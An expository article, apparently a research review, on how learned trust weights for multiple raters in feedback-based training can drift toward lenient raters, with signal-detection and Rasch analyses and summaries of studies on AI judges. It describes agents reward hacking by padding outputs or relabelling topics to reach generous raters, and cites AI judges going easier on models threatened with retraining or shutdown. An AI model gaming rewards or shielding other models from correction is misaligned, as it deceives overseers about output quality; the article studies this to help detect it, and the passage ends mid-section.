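# Telling Reliable Raters from Lenient Ones in Learned Trust Weights

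## How an agent learns which raters to trust

Reinforcement learning from feedback trains an AI agent on scores. The agent produces an output, such as an answer, a piece of code or a robot's movement. Raters, which can be people or other AI models, score the output, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's learned way of producing outputs is called its policy, and the number that training is meant to increase is called the reward.

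When there are several raters, their scores have to become one reward. The simplest method is a weighted average:

$$\hat r=\sum_m w_m\,y_m,\qquad \sum_m w_m=1$$

Here $y_m$ is the score from rater $m$ and $w_m$ is that rater's trust weight. Developers could set all the weights equal, but raters differ in skill and care, so an equal-weight average loses information by counting careless scores as much as careful ones. Some systems therefore learn the weights during training. Ideally, a trust weight tracks a rater's reliability, meaning how well the rater's scores separate good outputs from bad ones. It may instead track leniency, the tendency to score outputs higher than they deserve (the opposite is severity). Leniency drift is a shift of trust weight toward lenient raters beyond what their reliability justifies.

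Suppose rater A gives a sound report 7 points and a padded one 4, while rater B, who is generous to anything long, gives them 7 and 9. With equal weights the sound report earns 7 and the padded one 6.5, so training favours the sound one. If the weights move to 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, the sound report still earns 7, but the padded one now earns 8. The measured reward has gone up and the agent learns to pad. (Had B simply added two points to every report, the order of the reports would have stayed the same.)

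This is a case of reward hacking: raising the measured reward without doing the task better. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) traces the problem to the use of a proxy, a reward built from human annotations, AI labels or automatic checks, in place of the true objective, which nobody observes directly. Trouble starts wherever the proxy ranks outputs differently from the true objective. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an operational sign of it. Write $\hat J(\pi)$ for the measured performance of a policy $\pi$ and $J(\pi)$ for its independently assessed performance. The sign is a training step at which

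$$\hat J(\pi_{t+1})>\hat J(\pi_t)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi_{t+1})<J(\pi_t)$$

This can miss exploits that exist from the start of training or that raise the score without changing quality. The raw gap $\hat J-J$ is also a poor measure on its own, because it depends on the proxy's units and offset. With learned trust weights, shifting weight toward a lenient rater changes the offset, so the measured reward can rise even if the policy does not change.

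Whether weight shifts that way depends on the rule that updates it. Published systems use roughly three rules. They raise a rater's weight when the rater agrees with the agent, when the agent gets good results after relying on the rater, or when the rater is accurate in audits, which are occasional checks of an output against the truth.

### Agreement with the agent's own judgement

Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, studied a document classifier whose users send back corrected labels. Each document goes to a single user, so the system cannot compare several users on one document. It compares each user with itself instead:

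$$T(i)=\frac{\text{times the classifier's label matched user } i\text{'s label}}{\text{times user } i \text{ gave a label}}$$

The classifier first trained on a batch of correctly labelled documents, then accepted every user's labels for a short burn-in period. After that, it ignored any user whose score fell below a threshold, set at 0.3 in the main tests. A second variant ignored any user at or below the average score. The users were simulated in pools of five. Reliable users always returned the true label, noisy users picked a label at random, and confused users applied a fixed wrong mapping, such as labelling all medical posts as computer graphics. Lockhart and colleagues report that filtering improved later versions of the classifier.

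That batch of correct labels matters because it made the classifier roughly right before it began to grade its users, so agreement with it was some evidence that a user's labels were correct. An agent whose raters approve or reject its own outputs is in a weaker position. It tends to produce what its current estimate already counts as good, so a rater who approves an output is almost automatically agreeing with that estimate.

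An agent might estimate that 90 of 100 outputs are good when only 60 are, all of them among the 90. A rater who approves everything would agree with the agent on 90 outputs. A rater who makes no mistakes would agree on only 70 (the 60 good outputs and the 10 that both reject) and disagree on the 30 bad outputs that the agent counts as good. The lenient rater would get a trust score of 0.9 and the perfect rater 0.7, so the variant that excludes raters with below-average scores would exclude the perfect one.

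The judgement that raters must match can also be pooled from several raters. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) lets several trainers mark an agent's action as good or bad, combines their marks into one verdict by trust-weighted voting and a Bayesian calculation, and then updates trust from that verdict. A trainer who agrees with the verdict adds to their positive evidence $\alpha$, and one who disagrees adds to their negative evidence $\beta$. The amount added equals the confidence of the verdict. With a neutral starting assumption, trust equals $(\alpha+1)/(\alpha+\beta+2)$. The method doesn't check the verdict against any outside truth, and it assumes that more than half of the trainers do better than the base rate.

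In a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and fifty simulated trainers, the combined method was the most accurate in nearly all settings, although only 487 of 900 comparisons with simpler methods were statistically significant. However, each simulated trainer was equally accurate whether the correct answer was yes or no, so the test included no lenient trainers. If three out of five trainers approve whatever the agent does, the update rule counts this as evidence for trusting those three and against trusting the two who object, and the update is larger when approval is more uniform.

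The best evidence on how much the agent's own starting opinion matters comes from Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*. Their experts compare two behaviours at a time. The system learns a reward model $R$ together with a signed trust value $\alpha_k$ for each expert $k$, and it models the chance that the expert prefers behaviour $i$ to behaviour $j$ as

$$P(i\succ j)=\sigma\big(\alpha_k\,(R_i-R_j)\big)$$

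where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns any number into a probability. Trust rises when an expert's choices agree with the ranking that $R$ currently holds, shrinks toward zero when they look random, and turns negative when they run the other way, in which case the system flips the expert's labels and uses them in reverse. If $R$ happens to hold the reverse of the true ranking, good and hostile experts swap places.

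With three reliable experts and one who always answers backwards, all 200 runs that started from a blank reward model reached the correct ranking. Only 36% did when the reward model started with strong random preferences and the experts stayed the same. With one reliable expert and three backward ones, no run from a blank start reached the correct ranking. Across all 66 possible mixtures of ten experts, the blank start succeeded about 99% of the time where reliable experts outnumbered hostile ones. These results concern the circularity of the rule more than leniency, because extra points that a generous rater would add to both behaviours cancel out in a comparison.

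A milder version of the same problem appears in *Peer Learning* (2023), which trains groups of agents that advise each other. An agent early in training may reject an expert's advice because its own value estimates are still poor. In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) estimate the credibility of feedback from the learner's internal dynamics, such as how far the policy shifts between updates and how its uncertainty fluctuates. In their reinforcement learning tests, trust fell while rewards were corrupted and recovered after reliable feedback returned. They do not claim that such signals suffice against adversaries who adapt. A consistently generous rater would probably disturb the learning dynamics very little, so these signals are a doubtful defence against leniency too.

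### Payoff after relying on a source

An agent can also credit a source with what happened after it took the source's word. Yu (2016), in *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques*, develops this idea in a model called ACT, for Actor-Critic Trust. An agent there has to choose a service provider, and witnesses report on how providers have treated them. The agent weighs the reports, picks a provider and sees whether the provider delivers. In the experiments a success was worth 4 units after costs and a failure cost 1. Each witness $k$ whose report the agent used has a learning parameter $p_k$, which the payoff $r$ then updates:

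$$p_k\leftarrow p_k+\rho\,(r-\tilde r-\delta\,\theta_k)(1-\pi_k),\qquad \pi_k=\frac{e^{p_k}}{\sum_l e^{p_l}}$$

The baseline $\tilde r$ is a running average of earlier payoffs, so a witness gains only when the payoff is above that average. The constant $\rho$ is the learning rate, and $\pi_k$ is the resulting weight. The term $\theta_k$ is the share of times the witness recommended a provider who then failed. It adds a small extra penalty for unfair praise, scaled by $\delta$.

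In simulations with 100 witnesses, up to 80% of them lying, ACT reduced the agents' losses by about 25% relative to the strongest earlier method in the comparison. The reduction was about 18% when the liars rated providers too low and 30% when they rated them too high. Yu attributes this difference to the penalty for unfair praise.

This payoff rule does rather better against inflated reports than against harsh ones, which seems to be the opposite of leniency drift. This is because the payoff depends on whether the provider delivers, which the agent observes in the same time step and witnesses cannot affect. A coding agent whose programs run against a fixed set of tests is in a comparable position. An essay or a piece of strategic advice may have no such observable result, and a developer may be tempted to use a rating as the payoff.

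If $r$ is a rating, the rule favors generous raters instead of reliable ones. Suppose the agent consults one rater per round, either a generous one who gives 8 on average or a strict one who gives 5, and the baseline is 6.5. Whatever the quality of the work, the generous rater's scores average 1.5 above the baseline and the strict rater's average 1.5 below. With Yu's learning rate of 0.4 and equal starting weights, consulting each rater once raises the generous rater's weight from 0.5 to about 0.65. The penalty for unfair praise doesn't help, because $\theta_k$ counts recorded failures and a generous rating isn't recorded as one.

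*Peer Learning* has the same structure in a setting with a real environment. An agent's trust in a peer tracks the immediate reward that followed the peer's advice, and a refined version counts only the advantage of that advice over what the agent would have done alone. This refinement is sensible when rewards come from the environment, but if they were ratings, it would cancel a rater's constant generosity only if the same rater had scored both alternatives.

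### Audits against known answers

The remaining rule takes the test of a rater out of the hands of both the agent and the raters. Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning*, call their version Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA). They write the score from rater $m$ as the truth plus a systematic bias plus noise:

$$y_m=R^*(s,a)+b_m(s,a)+\varepsilon_m$$

$R^*(s,a)$ is the true reward for taking action $a$ in situation $s$, which the agent never sees in ordinary training. A truthful rater has a bias $b_m$ near zero, and a lenient rater has a positive one. A sycophantic rater's bias favours whatever the agent is already inclined to do, and an adversarial rater's bias opposes the true reward. Because the bias depends on the situation and the action, the model can represent a rater who is accurate about most things and lenient about one.

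At each step, with a small probability (10% in the main tests), the agent consults an "axiom" $z$: a fact that it can verify without any rater, such as a safety constraint. It then shrinks each trust weight according to the distance between the rater's score and that fact, and rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

$$w_m\leftarrow w_m\cdot\exp(-\eta\,|y_m-z|),\qquad w_m\leftarrow \frac{w_m}{\sum_k w_k}$$

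The constant $\eta$ sets how strongly errors reduce a rater's weight. The policy still trains on the weighted average of the scores, and the axiom serves only to check the raters. Raters gain no weight by being generous, because the absolute value penalizes a score that is too high as much as one that is too low. A strict rater who ranks outputs perfectly but scores them a few points below the truth therefore also loses weight.

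ESA's guarantee rests on a condition that Ghasemi and Crowley call informational dominance. Let $l_m$ be rater $m$'s expected audit loss. The most accurate of the biased raters must still have a higher loss than the least accurate of the truthful ones, by some margin $\gamma>0$:

$$\min_{m'\in\text{biased}} l_{m'}-\max_{m\in\text{truthful}} l_m\ \ge\ \gamma$$

The total weight of the biased group after $t$ audits is then at most the ratio of biased to truthful raters times $e^{-\eta\gamma t}$. With eight biased raters, two truthful ones, $\eta=0.5$ and a margin of one point, the bound drops below 1% after 12 audits, or about 120 training steps at a 10% audit rate. The sizes of the two groups affect only the starting ratio, so a large biased majority delays the result but doesn't change it. But the condition covers only loss on audited items. A rater who is generous only on unaudited items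 can meet the truthful standard, so it matters which items are audited as well as how many.

Ghasemi and Crowley tested ESA in three simulated settings with 80% of the raters biased. One is a ten-by-ten grid in which the agent should reach a goal worth 20 points and avoid lava, which loses it 50. The biased raters report 10 points for a "candy" square that is worth nothing, and a loss of only 1 for stepping into lava. An agent that averaged the scores settled on the candy, as did one that used the median. The median usually protects against outliers, but here it falls among the biased 80%. The ESA agent recovered a safe policy after a short period of auditing.

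The audit in this test covers only the lava, not the candy. That was enough because the same raters misreported both and their error on the lava was so large. At $\eta=0.5$, an error of 49 points multiplies a rater's weight by about $2\times10^{-11}$, so a single audited step into lava practically removes the rater. Raters who told the truth about the lava and inflated only the candy would have kept their influence.

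In the second test, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, and eight of ten raters penalised any movement. Standard agents learned to stand still. The ESA agent reached a forward speed above 2 and did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward. The paper is inconsistent about what the audits used, which affects how significant this result is. In the description of the method, the audits use a "progress axiom", which checks whether the robot moves when it exerts effort. In the list of settings, the audit signal is the true reward. If the list is right, the agent had direct access to the true reward on a tenth of its steps, which is far more help than a sparse safety rule would give.

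The third test was a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of ten options to find the best, with no movement or planning. Ghasemi and Crowley compared ESA with the Dawid–Skene method, a standard procedure from 1979 that estimates each rater's error rate from how the raters agree with one another. When 80% of the raters were biased, Dawid–Skene did no better than a plain average. With either method, the agent kept losing reward at a constant rate throughout the test, while with ESA its losses levelled off.

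In a sweep over the share of biased raters, the consensus method performed very well at 20%, had begun to decline at 40%, and collapsed past 50%, as expected of a method that treats agreement among raters as evidence of truth. ESA continued to perform well as long as some truthful raters remained. It also tolerated considerable noise in the axiom, with performance declining gradually as the noise increased.

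All the methods failed when every rater was biased. Ghasemi and Crowley report that ESA's trust weights went to zero in that case and that the agent behaved roughly at random. This seems inconsistent with the published algorithm, whose rescaling step forces the weights to sum to one. An agent that normalises its weights always trusts at least one rater, so when all the raters are lenient it will trust whichever one happens to do least badly in the audits.

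Ghasemi and Crowley name hand-designed axioms as the main limitation of their framework. Someone has to write down in advance a fact that is both checkable and revealing about the raters, which is easy for lava on a grid and much harder for the tone of a medical answer. The other weakness, shared by the work on agreement and payoff, is that the raters are simulated, with errors that follow a formula the experimenters chose. Human raters get tired, know some subjects better than others, and can be lenient toward one kind of output for reasons that no formula in these tests represents. The experiments show that audits can overrule a biased majority when the bias shows up in the audited items, but they give little evidence of how often real people's bias would show up there.

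### Three proposed signs of leniency drift

Developers usually cannot see leniency directly, but they can log trust weights and scores and look for three signs of drift. The first is that raters who give higher scores on average get higher trust weights. The second is that trust weights stop matching raters' accuracy on gold items, which are outputs of known quality mixed in to check the raters. The third is that trust in a group of raters rises while independent reviewers, whose scores affect neither the reward nor the trust weights, find the policy's outputs getting worse.

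## Reliability and leniency as two properties of a rater

Interpreting any of these signs requires separate measures of reliability and leniency, which signal detection theory provides. The theory describes an observer who gets noisy evidence that something is present and says yes whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Here the observer is a rater, the evidence is the quality the rater perceives in an output, and saying yes means approving the output.

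Suppose a rater's impressions of bad outputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and impressions of good outputs follow the same distribution moved up to mean $d'$. The distance $d'$ ("d-prime") is the rater's sensitivity, which measures reliability for yes-or-no verdicts. At $d'=0$ the rater cannot tell good from bad at all. The threshold $t$ is a separate matter, and lowering it produces more approvals of good and bad outputs alike. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

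$$\text{true approval rate}=\Phi(d'-t),\qquad \text{false approval rate}=\Phi(-t)$$

Take three raters:

| Rater | Sensitivity $d'$ | Threshold $t$ | True approval rate | False approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| C | 1 | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

A and B are equally sensitive, and B simply sets a lower bar. C is lenient and also perceives quality poorly.

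Nobody observes $d'$ or $t$ directly, but both follow from the two approval rates. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, in which $H$ is the true approval rate, $F$ the false approval rate and $z$ the inverse of $\Phi$:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad c=-\tfrac12\big(z(H)+z(F)\big)$$

The criterion $c$ is the signed distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the two distributions, and negative values indicate leniency. A has a criterion of 0, while B and C both have −1. By this measure C is as lenient as B, so its higher false approval rate comes entirely from weaker perception.

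Dong and colleagues study language models that decide whether to act, which is the same kind of yes-or-no decision. On a test of when to use a tool, two models had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on examples that need the tool and examples that don't), at 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, and the other used it on most examples. The researchers also shifted the criterion, with no significant change in sensitivity, by training four models on copies of themselves with adjusted internal activations.

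Instructions can also move a rater's threshold. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a more lenient rubric changed 32% to 70.5% of an AI judge's safety verdicts, depending on the judge, and at least 99% of those changes were toward leniency.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) uses a simpler definition of leniency, the average excess of a rater's scores over the correct ones, and lists the false approval rate separately. The average excess is easy to compute, but it depends on the share of outputs that are good. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates accuracy when few answers are correct and understates it when most are. With the same threshold, rater A approves 36% of outputs when 30% are good, which looks lenient, and 64% when 70% are good, which looks severe. Rater B looks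 lenient until about 96% of the outputs are good.

### What each verdict is worth

A verdict is evidence to the extent that it is more likely for a good output than for a bad one. The log-likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{approval: }\ln\frac{H}{F},\qquad \text{rejection: }\ln\frac{1-H}{1-F}$$

Positive values count in favour of the output and negative ones against it. The last two columns below give the chance that an output is good after one verdict, assuming it was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand.

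| Rater | Value of an approval | Value of a rejection | Chance good if approved | Chance good if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.67 | −1.67 | 84% | 16% |
| B | +0.67 | −3.09 | 66% | 4% |
| C | +0.30 | −1.53 | 57% | 18% |

B's approvals are weak evidence because B approves half of all bad outputs. B's rejections are the strongest evidence in the table because B rejects only about 2% of good outputs. Even C's rejections count nearly as much as A's. If A approves an output and B rejects it, the values add up to −1.42, so the output has a 19% chance of being good.

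Engineers who combine yes-or-no detectors have used this rule for decades. *Heart Rate Variability and Respiration Signal as Diagnostic Tools* (2016), a study of sepsis in newborns, takes it from Chair and Varshney's 1986 work and gives each detector one weight for a yes and another for a no. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) uses the same pair of weights. According to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026), the rule requires that both rates be known for every source and that the sources' errors be independent given the truth. If B and C both accept the same fluent mistakes, adding their values overstates the evidence.

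A single trust weight cannot capture that a rater's rejections are more informative than their approvals, which takes two numbers. If an approval counts as $+w$ and a rejection as $-w$, no value of $w$ gives B both +0.67 for an approval and −3.09 for a rejection.

When the same raters judge every output, weights alone still rank the outputs correctly. B's two values are −1.21 plus or minus 1.88, and the constant −1.21 shifts every total by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the order. The weights are then 1.67 for A, 1.88 for B and 0.91 for C. B's weight is slightly above A's although they are equally sensitive, so a somewhat higher weight for a lenient rater is not always a mistake. Weights alone can give the wrong order when different raters judge different outputs. Suppose that only A judges one output, only B judges another, and both approve. The weights score the outputs 1.67 and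 1.88, which favours the second, but the evidence for them is 1.67 and 0.67, which favours the first.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found raters like C among 14 language models that judged feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models typically approved more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this weakness because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. By the formulas above, a judge at exactly 96% and 25% has a sensitivity of about 1.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but also approved the least valid feedback, 83.8%. Its sensitivity is also about 1.1, so it was stricter than the typical judge but no better at telling valid feedback from invalid.

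Jain and colleagues also tried a voting rule that gives rejections extra weight. A simple majority of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting an item when at least four judges objected caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback. They needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold, and the rule still missed most of the invalid feedback because pooling judges who are all insensitive to errors adds limited information.

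### What leniency does to training

An agent can learn from a lenient rater. Many training methods generate several outputs for the same task and credit each one with its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) works out what this does with yes-or-no rewards. The average difference in credit between good and bad outputs is

$$\frac{H-F}{\sigma}$$

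where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The numerator, known as Youden's index, is 0.68 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.24 for C. It is positive for all three, so training with any one of them moves in the right direction on average.

The effect of leniency on the signal depends on how good the policy already is. When half of the outputs are good, the formula gives 1.37 for A, 1.09 for B and 0.62 for C. When 90% are good, it gives 1.63 for A and 1.86 for B, because B's rejections become rare and the division by $\sigma$ magnifies them. A lenient rater can therefore give a strong policy a clearer signal than a neutral rater can.

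*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment on code that added artificial errors to the pass-or-fail verdicts. With false rejections at 5%, raising false approvals from 5% to 50% lowered the peak test score only from 0.892 to 0.878. This small drop is weaker evidence that leniency is harmless than it appears, because the peak score was still 0.781 with both error rates at 50%, when the verdicts contain no information about correctness. Completely uninformative verdicts thus lowered the score by only about 0.11, and the lenient setting lost roughly an eighth of that. The results also come mostly from single runs.

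More importantly, the errors in that experiment were random, so a policy could not learn to cause them. If a rater approves anything long, the policy can learn to write long responses. Once it does, the false approval rate rises during training, so the formula above no longer applies.

### Severity on a numerical scale

Many raters give scores instead of verdicts. Educational testing has a standard way to separate the quality of an essay from the strictness of its grader, the many-facet Rasch model. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply it to AI raters in this form:

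$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\theta_n-\alpha_j-\delta_i-\tau_k$$

The left side is the log-odds that rater $j$ gives output $n$ the score $k$ on rubric item $i$ rather than the score one step lower. On the right, $\theta_n$ is the quality of the output, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of the rubric item, $\tau_k$ is the difficulty of reaching score $k$, and $\alpha_j$ is the rater's severity, which is negative for a lenient rater. If the other three terms cancel out, a rater with a severity of 0 gives the higher of two neighbouring scores half the time. A rater with a severity of −1 gives it 73% of the time, and one with a severity of +1 gives it 27%.

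The model can estimate severity because several raters score the same outputs. A rater who consistently scores those outputs lower than the others do has a higher $\alpha$, and the model can then correct that rater's scores for other outputs. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) uses the model to separate output quality from the severity of the people who give feedback on AI systems.

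Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate social media comments for hatefulness and compared the results with a scale built from the ratings of 11,143 people. A severe rater here is one who is less likely than others to call a given comment hateful. The models and the people put the comments in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.916), but the models differed systematically from people in severity. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity correlated at 0.52 with a general index of capability. Capability and severity can therefore be correlated in a group of raters even though they are separate properties, and a trust weight that follows one may appear to follow the other.

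*Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) points out that raters of different severity should give different scores to the same comment. Their disagreement doesn't make them unreliable, as long as each one is consistent. Raters can also agree closely on a biased assessment.

The basic Rasch model assumes that all raters are equally consistent, so it can represent the difference between A and B but not the one between B and C. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, relax this assumption. For a single rubric item, and in the notation above, a simplified version of their model is

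$$\ln\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)}=\phi_j\,(\theta_n-\alpha_j-\eta_{jn}-\tau_k)$$

The factor $\phi_j$ is the rater's discrimination, the counterpart of $d'$. A rater with a small $\phi_j$ gives similar scores to good and bad work. The term $\eta_{jn}$, which the basic model leaves out, is extra severity or leniency toward a particular subject. The full model also lets a rater's discrimination change over a session, as it would with fatigue, and lets a score depend on the work the rater saw just before.

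### Three kinds of leniency

Constant leniency is the simplest kind. The rater's $\alpha_j$ is low, every output benefits equally, and a single correction removes the effect.

Leniency toward weak outputs is more damaging. A rater who gives 8 to work worth 8 and 6 to work worth 3 has shrunk a difference of five points to two. With the same amount of noise in the scores, the rater separates good from bad less well, so this kind of leniency lowers reliability too. Subtracting a constant would lower the strong output's score along with the weak one's. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a case of this leniency in three somewhat older AI judges. When the instructions mentioned consequences for the model under evaluation, such as retraining or shutdown, the judges called fewer responses unsafe, and the effect was generally largest for borderline bad ones. The researchers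 could check the written reasoning of only one judge, and it never mentioned the consequences.

Flattery is leniency toward a particular source, and the concern is leniency toward the policy being trained. In Mignemi and colleagues' terms, $\eta$ is negative for the policy's outputs and near zero for outputs from other sources. If a rater scores only the policy, $\alpha$ and $\eta$ always appear together, and no amount of data can separate them. To detect flattery, the rater must also score outputs of similar quality from other sources.

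Most of the evidence on flattery concerns AI judges that favour their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) warns that a judge may score its own outputs higher simply because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is hard. It therefore counts only how much more often a judge favours its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model of comparable ability.

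General strictness can hide favouritism. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which covers medical answers, a GPT judge called Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than outside judges did, the most negative figure of any judge. It still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition. Its answers were good (second overall), but it was also one of the two judges with the strongest self-preference in rank. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores but ranked its answers above only 30.2% of competitors. Part of the problem is that a half-point from a generous judge doesn't mean the same as one from a strict judge.

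*Preference Leakage* (2025) finds that judges also favour models trained on data from a model related to the judge, a common situation when one company's models supply both the training data and the ratings. Labels can bias judges too. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges rate selections instead of written text, which removed writing style as a clue. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know the source. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whatever its true source. Hiding the source is therefore an easy precaution, though a judge may still recognise the policy's style in ordinary text.

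### A perfect ranker who adds two points

Under these definitions, a rater who ranks every output correctly but adds two points to each score is perfectly reliable and lenient by a constant amount. The extra points cancel out when training compares outputs scored by that rater. This works only if the scale has room at the top. On a ten-point scale, outputs worth 8, 9 and 10 would all get 10, and the rater would no longer rank perfectly.

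Leniency can distort training when different raters score different outputs. If a generous rater gives 8 to an output worth 6, and an accurate rater gives 7 to an output worth 7, training favours the worse output. When outputs are assigned to raters at random, such errors roughly cancel over many outputs and mainly slow learning. But if the generous rater handles all the legal questions, for example, the agent gets two extra points for legal answers regardless of quality.

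The problem is worse if the agent can influence who rates its reports. Suppose a system assigns reports to raters by a topic label that the agent writes. The agent can then earn two points by changing the label, which is easier than improving the report. Every rater may be perfectly reliable, so checking reliability would not uncover the problem.

Developers can correct for leniency by subtracting each rater's usual excess, if they can estimate it. Average scores alone are not enough to do so when raters see work of different quality. Developers could also discard the scores and keep only each rater's ranking, but that loses information, and if each rater sees only one output, there is nothing to rank. *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (2018) proves that even when raters distort the scale arbitrarily, some methods that use the scores outperform every method that uses only the rankings.

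### An audit of twelve AI essay judges

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured severity and reliability separately in 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, scored from 0 to 1,000. The other 1,400 were in English, each also scored by two trained human raters. Every judge scored every essay three times, except that one judge became unavailable before the English part began. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the scores, although the record of that date is in the author's own files and the work is a preprint.

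On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B scored 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 189 points below it. But all 12 judges' correlations with the human scores were between 0.47 and 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick both had a correlation of 0.53, although their average scores were 149 points apart. Adding a constant to all of a rater's scores, or subtracting one, doesn't change the correlation, so a trust weight based on correlation would not distinguish between these two judges.

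The human reference came from essay-correction websites that do not identify their graders, so the zero point is uncertain, but that doesn't affect the spread between judges. On the English essays, the two trained human raters' averages differed by about 1% of the scale, while the judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. A range over 11 judges will naturally exceed a gap between two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations and found that the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large.

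Eleven of the 12 judges were stricter than the reference, whereas Jain and colleagues found agreeable judges. *Judging the Judges*, a conference abstract on English essays, reports a language model that matched a human expert's severity. Severity appears to depend on the task and the rubric as well as on the judge. In Sunkavalli's data, asking for one overall score instead of five sub-scores changed some judges' severity by most of a standard deviation of the human scores. Rewording the rubric barely changed the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

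Severity also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is a statistical artefact, because an essay with an unusually low human score may have been graded too harshly by chance. Sunkavalli removed the artefact by sorting the English essays by one human's scores and comparing the judges' scores with the other human's. The pattern held clearly in two of the four essay sets, was absent in one and reversed in the last. Leniency toward weak work is therefore real in some tasks, and a single correction per judge won't always remove it.

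Several hypotheses failed. Sunkavalli expected that correcting for severity would change which judges agreed best with humans, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the agreement scale, well short of the 0.107 needed to rule out chance. The test could not have detected effects smaller than that, so the result only limits how large the effect might be. The hypothesis that judges would match human accuracy also failed, since the best judge came closer to one human rater than the other human did in only one of the four English sets. Repeating the scoring made a judge's scores more stable but no more accurate.

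Sunkavalli tested a hypothesis about halo, the tendency to let an overall impression influence every sub-score. The hypothesis passed narrowly when judges and humans were compared on different essays, but the result reversed direction when both scored the same ones. Sunkavalli treats the question as open.

Sunkavalli's last failed prediction was that a new version of a judge would differ in severity but not in agreement with humans. Severity did shift in all five comparisons, by more than chance would explain, but agreement also clearly changed in four of them.

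| Version change | Shift in average score (points of 1,000) | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | Rose |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | Fell slightly |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | Rose |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | No clear change |

The shifts go in both directions, even within one family of models. The models run behind a commercial service, and changes in that service may partly explain the shifts. Whatever the cause, an agent's reward can jump during training with no change in its policy, and a trust weight learned for the old version of the rater is still applied to a new version with a different threshold.

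Sunkavalli tested a remedy, though without registering the test in advance. People and the judge score the same small set of anchor essays, and the average difference between their scores becomes a constant correction to the judge's scores. This lowered the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors and 160 with 100. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about individual essays, which a constant correction cannot fix. At a pass mark of 600, one severe judge wrongly failed 56% of all essays before correction. Afterward, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

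Anchors worked better against version changes. Correcting each version separately reduced the spurious 133-point drop to almost nothing on average. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions detected four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays to detect.

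## What raters' scores can show without known answers

Developers usually have far more scores than outputs of known quality, so a leniency test that needed only scores would be easy to run. When several raters judge the same outputs, their scores show which raters are more generous than others. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three AI judges voted on the same assertions. Claude passed 63.5% of them, GPT-5.4 passed 53.6% and Gemini passed 41.7%. These figures could mean that Claude is lenient, Gemini is severe, or both. Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed on 88.9% of the assertions, and on those their shared verdict decides the majority vote, even if Gemini is the only accurate judge.

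Collecting more averages doesn't help much. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 14 language models each judged feedback written by all 14. If $g_i$ is the share of writer $i$'s feedback that is valid, judge $j$ should approve a share

$$P_{ij}=g_iH_j+(1-g_i)F_j$$

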